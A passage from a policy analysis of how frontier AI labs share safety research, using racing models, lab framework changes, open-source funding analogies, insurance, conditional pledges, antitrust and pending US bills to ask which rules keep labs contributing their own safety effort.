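Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantified the speed-up. In the model, three labs race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends a fixed 5% of its computing on safety research and chooses how to split the rest between making models more capable and serving customers. A lab that arrives earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three labs' stakes. In the baseline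 case, the labs put 50% of their computing into capability research, finish in 18 months, and run a 75% risk of catastrophe.

Gan then imposed a 25% safety share on every lab. The risk fell to 53.6%, even though the labs raised their capability research to 75%, the most the rule allowed. If they had stayed at 50%, Gan's equations would put the risk at about 46%. The speed-up therefore cancelled roughly a quarter of the reduction in risk that the rule would otherwise have achieved.

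Gan tests what happens when the same safety research produces more knowledge, as it might if every lab could use better published methods. This is closer to a shared pool than a rule that forces labs to spend more. A 25% increase in productivity would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs didn't change their speed, but they speed up, and the risk falls only to 66%. For the larger increases that Gan tried, the extra speed cancelled between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

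Some speeding up is sensible, since safer technology is worth having sooner. If the three labs agreed on the single pace that was best for all of them, they would also speed up as safety research improved. But they would raise the share of their computing spent on capability research only from 0.06% to 0.22%, and their risk would still fall, from 5.8% to 4.9%.

These numbers describe an assumed scenario. The 18 months and the 75% risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of competition so that the labs would choose 50%. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of competition makes them choose 50%, so the baseline race can't arise. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of 5% to 10%, though they didn't ask about a full-speed race. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026),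 nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the rate at which a catastrophe might occur.

Gan's model also can't show labs cutting their safety spending, because Gan held that spending fixed. Letting the labs choose would not help, since serving customers earns them nothing in the model and they would move the computing they use for it into safety. Testing whether shared safety work displaces labs' own requires a model in which safety spending competes with something labs value. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* describes a model in which labs split their money between safety and performance, but it studies how the price of computing changes that split, not how a shared pool does.

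### When sharing makes labs more careful

Better shared safety research can also help labs hold back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of their top speed. If the leading firm's model gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own model improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. Profits therefore grow at α − β if both develop at top speed, and at g(α − β) if both stay level with safety research.

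Each firm gives up (1 − g)(α − β) of growth by staying level with safety research, which is worthwhile if the risk from racing is higher than that. Suppose racing would raise profits by 10% a year and carries a constant risk of disaster whenever the firms are ahead of safety. If safety research advances at 40% of top speed, the two firms are better off both holding back when that risk is above 6% a year. If it advances at 80%, the threshold falls to 2%. Faster safety progress therefore makes mutual restraint easier to sustain, but it never rules out both firms racing.

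In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can avoid all risk by not getting ahead of safety research, and they can respond to each other at any moment. Gan's labs face some danger at every level of capability, and each chooses one pace and keeps it. Real labs can respond to a rival's releases, but it is far from clear that any fixed level of capability is completely safe. Safety research also advances on its own in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so no firm pays for it or can free-ride on it.

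Sharing can also be part of a bargain. According to *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), rivals can sometimes reduce the danger if the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return. Armstrong and colleagues similarly suggest sharing discoveries to build trust, since teams that are less bothered by losing take more precautions.

Publishing capability research could also slow a race. In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose jointly. Gan warns that real labs publish late, keep some results private, and can't stop foreign rivals from reading the rest.

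A shared warning may speed up a rival, because a lab that reports a dangerous ability in its own model also hints at how far its research has got. In the model in Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), a rival that receives a verified warning sometimes speeds up even though it believes the warning. Labs that are ahead have the most to lose from being pursued, so they stay silent more often.

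In Ding's model, voluntary warnings still reduce the expected risk of an accident if labs report only to prevent accidents, because a lab that expected a warning to do more harm than good would keep quiet. Paying labs to report weakens this safeguard, since a lab might then send a warning that adds more risk than it removes. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't pay for warnings, as far as is known, but it sends them to the companies most likely to react by speeding up.

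### What labs have disclosed

The obvious test is to compare a lab's spending on safety staff and computing before and after it began to use shared work. There seem to be no public records that would allow this comparison for the main labs. Total spending would also be misleading, because a lab that doubled its safety team while growing fourfold would have halved the team's share of the lab.

OpenAI's safety reviews offer one of the few public signs of change over time. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions 2025 reports that the company had greatly shortened them since releasing GPT-4. OpenAI was also using automated tests, so shorter reviews may not have meant less checking. If they did, competition would explain the change at least as well as reliance on other people's safety work.

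Labs' published safety frameworks, which describe how they will handle dangerous abilities, give better evidence of how they respond to one another. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework.

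Anthropic went further in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the company's original policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the new version dropped this pledge. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The July 2026 edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

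These changes look like the reverse of free-riding, because OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's argument are about doing less when others do less. Safety commitments of this kind are strategic complements, meaning that when one lab does more, the others have more reason to do so too. If shared work made the least careful lab more careful, the others would lose one of their stated reasons for relaxing. But the same logic can lead every lab to do less, and a company can always point to a careless rival.

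In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants similarly took account of their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. But in a theoretical model of rival states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is only moderately hostile waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology.

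Gan's model gives only partial support to Anthropic's argument. If one of the three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two cut the share of their computing they spend on it from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is just over a quarter of what a rule for all three would achieve. Anthropic would reply that a lab that pauses may lose its ability to do useful safety research, a possibility the model leaves out. If that research feeds the shared pool, the other labs would lose it too.

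### How labs differ from the users of open-source code

A library such as curl has so many users that none of them would notice if one more stopped contributing. Frontier labs are few, so each can see roughly what the others publish and would suffer a larger share of any harm to the industry. Blomquist and colleagues borrow the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", whose members have enough resources and interest to provide a public good whatever others do. They apply it to powerful states, but a very large lab might also find it worthwhile to pay for safety research that its rivals use.

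Having few labs is a weaker protection against racing. In Gan's model, two labs put 11% of their computing into capability research and run a 53% risk of catastrophe. With three labs, these figures rise to 50% and 75%, and with four, to 95% and 81%.

Labs also compete with each other much more directly than curl's users do. A carmaker that gives curl nothing doesn't win customers from the hospitals that also use curl, but a lab that saves two months on safety testing might win customers from another lab. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, describes how this competition could start a race to the bottom. When one company cuts safety work to move faster, the others expect to fall behind and have a reason to do the same. All of them could end up in about the same positions as before, with more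 dangerous products.

Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from speed, don't race to the bottom in the same way. They answer that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive for drug companies. These pressures are weaker for AI companies. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, and the developer may not know either. Much of the harm could fall on people who never bought the product. A company also can't lose more than it is worth, so it has little financial reason to consider damage from a catastrophe beyond that amount.

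Commercial pressure is therefore likely to keep a lab working on faults that its customers notice, such as a model that invents facts or leaks their data, however much research its rivals publish. It does far less to keep labs working on rare and severe dangers, where a lab would gain most by leaving the work to others. Askell and colleagues add that the people who run and work for AI companies care about more than profit, which mostly pushes towards more safety. They also concede that being first may not matter much, since a follower can learn from the leader's research for free. That would reduce the pressure on labs to skimp on safety.

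Askell and colleagues see shared research as a remedy. They list five conditions that help rivals cooperate: trust between companies, shared gains from cooperation, shared losses if it fails, little to lose from being the only one to cooperate, and little to gain from being the only one to cheat. Working together on safety could build trust, but it does little to reduce the gain from cheating, because a lab can contribute generously to joint research and still rush its own model to market.

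Safety work can also make a model more capable, which is rarely true of security work on a shared library. A method that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product. According to Blomquist and colleagues, testing procedures, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms are fairly easy to separate from capability, while alignment and reliability research are not. This gives labs a reason of their own to do alignment research even when others are doing it, so free-riding should be less of a problem there. If they publish the results, the shared method may help every lab build more powerful models, without any lab deciding to take more risk.

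Blomquist and colleagues worry that merely describing AI safety as a public good could discourage private investment, because companies would expect to pay for advances and then give them away. This description might also blur the responsibility of the few companies that build the most powerful systems. Paying companies for research they publish would address part of the worry about investment, and holding each lab responsible for its own models would address the worry about responsibility.

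Some labs may not use shared safety work at all. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, a forum post about the probability of an AI catastrophe, argues that financial incentives may lead reckless labs to reject even convincing safety research. Careful labs face the same incentives, but their leaders' values offer some protection. If so, published methods would mostly help the labs that need them least. The argument is weaker for methods that also improve the product, since reckless labs would want those too.

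### The same flaw in every lab

If every lab relied on the same alignment method, they could all fail in the same way. Suppose three labs each develop their own method, and each method has an independent 10% chance of a hidden flaw. The chance that at least one lab has a flawed method is about 27%, and the chance that all three do is 0.1%. Now suppose the labs pool their research and adopt one better method, with a 5% chance of a flaw. Either every lab has the flaw or none does, so the chance that at least one lab has it and the chance that all three do are both 5%.

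If one flawed model is enough to cause a catastrophe, sharing cuts the risk from 27% to 5%. If labs with sound models could detect and contain a flawed one, a catastrophe would require all three models to be flawed, and sharing would make it fifty times more likely. The example probably overstates the benefit of separate methods, because labs that read the same research and use similar training data are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

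If every lab trains its models until they pass the same tests, such a flaw could reach every model if those tests miss it. Labs can reduce this danger by sharing their alignment methods while keeping some tests of their own, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done before they ran their tests on each other's models in 2025. But a lab has less reason to pay for private tests when good ones are free, and cutting those tests could do more harm than cutting research on new methods.

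## Which rules keep members contributing?

Members keep contributing when they would lose something definite by stopping, such as access to the pool, a licence or affordable insurance, and when somebody else can check their contributions. Rules about money are the easiest to enforce, but a member that pays its share can still neglect its own systems. Getting members to maintain their own security takes inspectors and a penalty they can't ignore.

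### Access in return for contribution

The Cyber Threat Alliance's daily quota shows that requiring members to contribute can work when a group can withhold the benefit and its members have plenty to give. The same rule doesn't work for a published alignment method or a free library, because neither can be withheld from anyone.

A group can withhold some benefits from members that don't contribute, but this harms everyone when safety depends on the weakest member. Suppose a lab discovers a trick that makes models explain how to build a weapon, and the Frontier Model Forum refuses to tell a member that has never reported anything. Attackers would then use the trick on that member's model, which would harm the people the Forum is meant to protect.

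The Multi-State ISAC's compromise, which gives non-payers most warnings late, suits AI badly because an attack can spread in hours. Labs could instead send urgent warnings to everybody and reserve other benefits for contributors. Unpublished test questions are a good candidate because they lose their value once developers can train on them, so the group has to keep them private anyway. Another is pooled computing for safety tests, which Felstead (2025) lists as a form of cooperation in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* and thinks would help smaller labs.

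A group should also be careful about what it counts as a contribution. In Ding's model, paying for warnings can speed up rivals, and rewarding labs for reporting dangerous abilities in their AI models could do the same. Contributing tests carries less of that risk.

### Fees and levies scaled to size or use

A member can avoid a membership fee by leaving, as most of the Multi-State ISAC's members did, whereas a levy is compulsory. Australian farmers, for example, pay levies on what they produce, and much of the money funds research that any farmer can use. No single farm would pay to breed better wheat for all the others, but a small levy on every tonne funds that work.

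Open source has only voluntary contribution rules. The Open Source Pledge, which began in 2024, asks companies to give maintainers at least $2,000 a year for each developer they employ. A company with 1,000 developers would owe at least $2 million a year. The pledge sets a fair amount but cannot make an unwilling company contribute.

Charging by use is harder, because nobody knows how many cars or routers contain a given library. Downloads are easier to count. If 1% of internet addresses really account for 83% of the bandwidth at the main store of Java libraries, a charge on the heaviest users would fall on few organisations. Many would keep a local copy instead of downloading the same file repeatedly, which would cut some waste but reduce what the charge raises. The money would also more naturally go to the store than to the libraries' maintainers.

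A levy raises the most new money from companies that were contributing nothing. Letting companies count their engineers' time towards what they owe would avoid penalising those that already contribute, but someone would have to decide how much that time is worth.

Frontier labs are few, and their spending is easier to estimate than anyone's use of curl. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, defines a "very large" developer partly by AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. A 0.1% levy on that minimum would raise $10 million per company, or $50 million from five companies, about five times what the AI Safety Fund started with. A 1% levy on the same five companies would raise $500 million.

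A levy can keep the pool funded even if no lab tests its own models more carefully. A lab might treat the payment as proof that it has done its part. Someone independent of the labs also needs to control the spending, since labs that chose the projects could direct the money towards research that improves their products.

### Matching grants compared with fixed grants

In the earlier example of four firms that depend on one library, a small fixed grant only replaced money the firms would have spent themselves. Each firm again gains 12·ln(X) from total effort X and pays 1 for each unit it supplies. Without help, the firms supply 12 units between them. For a fair comparison, the sponsor has the same budget of 12 under each rule.

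| What the sponsor offers | The firms pay | The sponsor pays | Total effort X |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed grant of 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| One unit for each unit the firms buy, up to 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| One unit for each unit the firms buy, up to 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| One unit for each unit the firms buy, up to 12 | 12 | 12 | 24 |

The fixed grant adds nothing to the total, while the full match doubles it for the same public money. The match with a limit of 6 also adds nothing, because once the firms reach the limit, each further unit costs them the full price. X is already 12 by then, so they stop. A match raises effort only if the firms are still receiving it when they decide whether to buy one more unit.

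Limits on matching are common because sponsors have budgets. When GitHub introduced sponsorship in 2019, it matched gifts to each developer up to $5,000 in the developer's first year. The Australian government matches farmers' research levies up to 0.5% of the value of the industry's output. Such limits are harmless where donors would otherwise have given much less than the limit.

Real grants don't replace private money as completely as in the table. Activity rose in the projects that Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund supported, although its grants weren't matches. A match gives nothing to a project with no donors, such as XZ Utils, which had one unpaid maintainer. Fixed grants are better for neglected projects, because those projects have little private money to displace. A match also funds whatever donors choose to pay for, so a sponsor that matched every payment to OpenSSL before Heartbleed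 would mostly have paid for more features. To fund review, it would have had to match only payments for review.

Governments now test labs' models at public expense, which is a fixed grant in kind. A lab could respond by running fewer tests of its own. To make the help more like a matching grant, a government institute could offer its testers' time in proportion to the testing a lab had already done and documented. Labs might pad their hours, so the institute would also have to judge the quality of the tests.

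### A minimum standard that outsiders check

A rule can also protect members' own effort directly by setting a minimum. The firm in the earlier example, which gains 12·ln(x + G) from its own effort x and the shared pool G, does 12 units of work alone and 6 with a pool of 6, so its protection stays at 12. If a regulator requires at least 8 units of own effort, protection rises to 14. If the minimum is 12, protection rises to 18, and the pool adds its full 6 units. To stop the pool from replacing any of a firm's own effort, the minimum must be at least what the firm would do without the pool.

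A minimum of 12 slightly lowers the firm's net gain, from 23.8 to 22.7. The rule is justified if the extra protection is worth more than this loss of 1.1 to the firm's customers and everyone else. If the pool only saves duplicate work, a minimum measured in hours or staff would waste money. A minimum measured by results, such as how well a model resists attacks, lets the firm keep that saving.

The nuclear industry's inspections and the chemical industry's audits suggest that a rule that keeps members contributing needs inspectors who judge results and a penalty that matters. California's 2025 AI law, SB 53, is looser. It lets labs design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, while public bodies verify what the labs say. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls the law a critical first step,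 but finds that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

Capacity is likely to be the main difficulty everywhere. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a rule requiring federal tests before release is only as strong as the testing centre's staff and tools. It also suggests that, with only about five frontier labs to assess, the government could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors.

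A low minimum may also lead careful labs to do less, if customers and officials treat it as sufficient. Publishing how far each lab exceeds the minimum would help careful labs get credit for the extra work.

### Legal duties on those who profit

Companies that build shared code into products make money from work they didn't pay for. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on these companies instead of on the volunteers who write the code. It covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to another device or a network.

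Makers have to check the components they use, including free ones. If they find a flaw in a component, they must tell its maintainer and share any fix they write. They have to list at least the main components in each product, which would have helped the many companies that didn't know they were using Log4j. They must also provide security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. A company that seriously breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

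The Act also recognises "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to open-source projects meant for commercial use. A steward must have a written security policy and cooperate with the authorities, and it has limited duties to report flaws and incidents, but it can't be fined for breaking these rules. Volunteers who only contribute to someone else's project have no duties under the Act.

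Most of the Act applies from December 2027, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. When a maker learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. It's too early to tell whether makers are sending more repairs to maintainers, because reporting began less than three months ago, the duty to share repairs hasn't started to apply, and the agency's first report on trends isn't due until 2028. Counting the repairs that companies send to a sample of projects before and after December 2027 would be a better test than counting reports to the authorities.

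The Act should lead companies to do more security work of their own and to contribute more, since a company that has to examine a library for its own product may as well send back what it finds. But it doesn't require anyone to pay a maintainer. Manufacturers may instead try to prove their diligence by sending already swamped volunteers questionnaires and more unchecked reports. Most manufacturers will also assess their own products, because only the more sensitive kinds need an outside assessor. Maintainers might earn income through the Act's provision for voluntary security attestations, which would let a project or its sponsors document that the code meets the Act's requirements.

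A similar rule could apply to AI safety tools. A lab that used a free testing program such as Petri or Inspect and found that models could fool it would have to tell the program's maintainers and share any fix. This would take the lab little effort, and the other labs that rely on the program would benefit. The rule would be hard to enforce, since only the lab would know what it had found.

### Liability and insurance

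Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, so it gives the company a reason to protect people who never bought its product. But a lab worth $200 billion that risks causing $1 trillion of damage could pay for at most a fifth of it.

Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes an October 2026 draft from lawmakers that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that liability for severe harm gives a developer's other duties consequences, but that turning this principle into a workable standard is the hardest part of the policy plan it examined.

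Insurance could give companies another inspector, the insurer, but it can also make them less careful, because an insured company loses less in an accident. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers limit it by inspecting customers, making them bear part of each loss, charging careless ones more, or refusing coverage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the study.

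Trout finds insurance most promising for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than a firm's customers, because the market does little to punish carelessness there and firms tend to be overconfident. But insurers don't always make the firms they cover safer. Critics cite insurers that underpriced risks to win business, failed to coordinate, or encouraged box-checking. So Trout doesn't expect an ordinary insurance market to work for AI, and proposes a narrow legal requirement for the few largest developers to insure against catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, one specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, would cover all of them. Trout would bar pure captives, insurers that belong to the company they insure, since the company would in effect be insuring itself.

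A single mutual would also have a reason to fund safety research. Suppose a project costs $30 million and would cut the expected losses of each of five labs by $15 million. No lab would pay for it alone, and neither would an insurer covering only one lab, because either would save only $15 million. A mutual covering all five would save $75 million in claims. It could fund the project by adding $6 million to each lab's premium, leaving each lab $9 million better off.

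An insurer owned jointly by the labs would solve the free-rider problem for research that reduces insured losses. It would do nothing about harms outside the policy, and no insurer could pay out after a catastrophe that destroyed the economy it depends on. Premiums would be guesses at first, because there is no history of such losses. The labs might also agree to keep the insurer's inspections lenient, although each would have a reason to want strict ones, since it would be paying for the others' accidents.

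The premium would have to depend on what each member does to make its own operations safe, as it does at the nuclear companies' mutual insurer. A flat premium would pay for the shared research and leave each lab free to use the extra safety to develop faster.

### Pledges that bind only once enough others sign

A lab that pauses alone may lose ground without making anyone much safer. A conditional pledge removes this risk because it binds a lab only once enough rivals have made the same promise. Crowdfunding sites work similarly, charging backers only if a project reaches its target.

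The threshold for a pledge, meaning how many members must sign before it takes effect, matters a great deal for the four firms that share a library. Each firm gains 26.8 when all of them give 3 units, and 34.5 when all give 12. If a pledge to give 12 takes effect only when all four sign, a refusal by any firm would return everyone to 26.8, so all four gain by signing.

If three signatures are enough and three firms sign, each signer gains 31.0, which is still better than 26.8. The fourth firm contributes nothing and gains 43.0, so each firm would prefer to stay out while the other three sign. Requiring all four signatures removes that temptation but lets any one firm block the agreement.

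Some treaties take effect only after enough countries join. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the protocol couldn't take effect without Russia, which gave Russia a great deal of bargaining power before it ratified in 2004. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer also had a threshold, but it restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave members a way to make staying out expensive.

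For AI, Felstead lists an agreement to pause development if a model crosses a safety threshold, an idea that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out in 2023. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in 2026, arguing that the least careful developers would set the pace. A conditional pledge would answer that argument, because it would bind Anthropic only if those developers had signed too. Someone would still need to verify that a lab had stopped, since rivals can see each other's releases but not their training runs. A foreign lab could also refuse to sign, and American labs have little to threaten it with.

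### What competition law lets rivals agree on

Labs that agree to delay a model are competitors limiting what they sell, and US courts applying antitrust law are very suspicious of that. They generally treat agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output as illegal without considering their benefits. They judge most other cooperation by weighing its benefits against its harm to competition. Joint safety tests, exchanges of incident reports and shared alignment research would normally get this more lenient treatment, provided labs didn't also exchange prices or product plans.

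Felstead examines possible antitrust objections to cooperation between labs, including limits on output and exchanges of sensitive commercial information. The possibility of an antitrust case may deter labs even if they would win it. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had recognised in guidelines that competitors sometimes need to collaborate and that consumers can benefit, but they withdrew the guidelines in 2024. Anthropic asked that year for guidance on what safety coordination the law allows.

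Cooperation on safety among competitors warrants some suspicion. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers and their trade association, which had been cooperating on equipment to reduce smog. It accused them of using the arrangement to avoid competing over the equipment and to delay installing it, and the companies settled. If the accusation was right, the members had used a shared pool of safety research to do less collectively. Companies can also use a standards body to shut out rivals. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1988, makers of steel tubing for electrical wires had packed a meeting with new members to vote down a standard that would have allowed plastic tubing. The court held that they could be liable under antitrust law.

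In July 2026 two senators and two representatives introduced a bill to create an exemption for AI security. According to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), companies could share information about AI security risks in good faith, and could agree to delay or limit the release of a high-risk model if they gave written notice first. They could coordinate through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. The attorney general could ask a court to stop anyone abusing the exemption. Google endorsed the bill.

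The exemption would permit cooperation but not require it. It is modelled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which also removed legal obstacles, but almost nobody contributed to the government's sharing programme in 2017. That act's protections were due to lapse at the end of September 2026 unless Congress extended them, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The exemption could matter much more for joint pauses, which a lab's lawyers would probably forbid today.

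### Which rule suits which kind of safety work

| How efforts combine | Rules that suit it | A rule that suits it badly |
|---|---|---|
| Best shot, such as finding a new alignment method | A levy, a public grant or a mutual insurer that pays the team most likely to succeed | Equal contributions from everyone, which duplicate work |
| Total effort, such as writing tests | Matching grants, levies, or access to private tests for those who contribute | A fixed grant to something members already fund |
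| Weakest link, such as blocking misuse | A checked minimum, or a pledge that needs everyone's signature | Excluding members who contribute little |
| Own effort made more useful by the pool, such as fitting a shared method to a model | A larger pool, with checks on whether members use it | A levy alone, if labs treat paying as a substitute for applying the results |

A lab's own tests of its own model belong partly in the second row and partly in the fourth. Free tests from other labs replace some of them, but someone still has to act on the results. A rule for labs therefore has to cover both what each lab gives to others and what it does with its findings.

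### The Accord and the planned Standards Authority

In the White House Accord, each lab makes promises about its own effort, and competition law does little to prevent such promises. The Accord's weakness is that each lab hires its own auditor and sets its own minimum standards. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force, which agreed the deadlines with the labs, has no statutory authority. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the Accord as a path to self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI open.

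The Accord isn't a conditional pledge either. Its six signatories are bound, so far as they are bound at all, whatever other companies do.

The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could supply the common minimum that the Accord lacks, but a lab could avoid its standards by not joining. The labs could rely on other institutions to penalize those that don't join, as the nuclear industry did. Large customers might require certification in their contracts, or a mutual insurer might refuse to cover an uncertified lab. The law could also make membership compulsory, as it does for brokers.

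### The bills before Congress

Three bills would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

| | What a lab must do itself | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Monitor its models, to standards it sets | An auditor it hires, and its own board | No set penalty |
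| Planned Standards Authority | Test models and report incidents, to common standards | Auditors that the Authority certifies | Not yet announced |
| FRONTIER Act | Write, publish and follow its own safety framework | Yearly auditors, and licensed verifiers for the largest labs | Up to $1 million per violation per day, and up to $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| MONITOR Act | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Independent verifiers and the government | The model can't be released |
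| SAFE AI Act | Meet the government's safety standards before a model is used, even internally | Government evaluators inside the company | A blocked release, fines, and liability for harm to outsiders |

The details in the FRONTIER row come from the version introduced in July 2026, which its sponsors have since revised. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that grow with a developer's size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents to the government. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years must also have a published safety framework and a yearly outside audit. Those with more than $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of AI spending must retain a licensed verifier that can see their records at any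 time. According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, roughly five companies are in this top group.

If a verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who can suspend the model's development or use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a fresh finding.

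FRONTIER's fines are far higher than those under existing state laws, which cap the total at between $1 million and $3 million, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. The fine for one continuing violation could reach the highest of these caps in three days and $365 million in a year. That is a lot for a company that only just qualifies for the top group, but only about 1% of the $30 billion that OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise in September. The power to suspend a model is probably a stronger threat to the richest labs.

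FRONTIER has two weak points in getting labs to put in their own effort. The largest labs would choose and pay their verifiers, though the government would license the verifiers and Congress's auditors would report every year on their independence. The computing threshold could also become too high to cover dangerous models if labs learn to train them with less computing. The July version would let the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it.

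The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline in November and the draft text on 2 December. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would also let the government's testing centre limit how fast a lab's models improve and require a set level of human oversight. Unlike a minimum testing standard, these powers would address the danger that labs respond to better shared safety work by developing faster.

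Labs could rely on government evaluators instead of doing their own testing, as they might now rely on free public tests. This is less likely under SAFE and MONITOR, because a model that fails can't be released. Each failure would delay the lab's product, so the lab would want to find the faults first. But if the government's tests are easy to pass, labs may prepare for them and do little else. Government evaluators would also be exposed to political pressure.

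The bills do much less for the shared pool. FRONTIER would make redacted audit reports and reports on new models public, so other labs could learn from them. But incident reports would go to the government and to any state attorneys general who ask for them, so other labs would benefit only if the regulator passed on the lessons. The July version also has no levy or research fund, so shared safety research would depend on what labs and governments chose to contribute.

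The most demanding rules would take the longest to arrive. Most of SAFE would take effect only 18 months after it became law, though the commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. FRONTIER's July version gave the regulator 180 days to write its main rules. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. For now, federal checks on labs' own effort depend mainly on the Accord's voluntary promises. California, New York and Illinois have binding laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).
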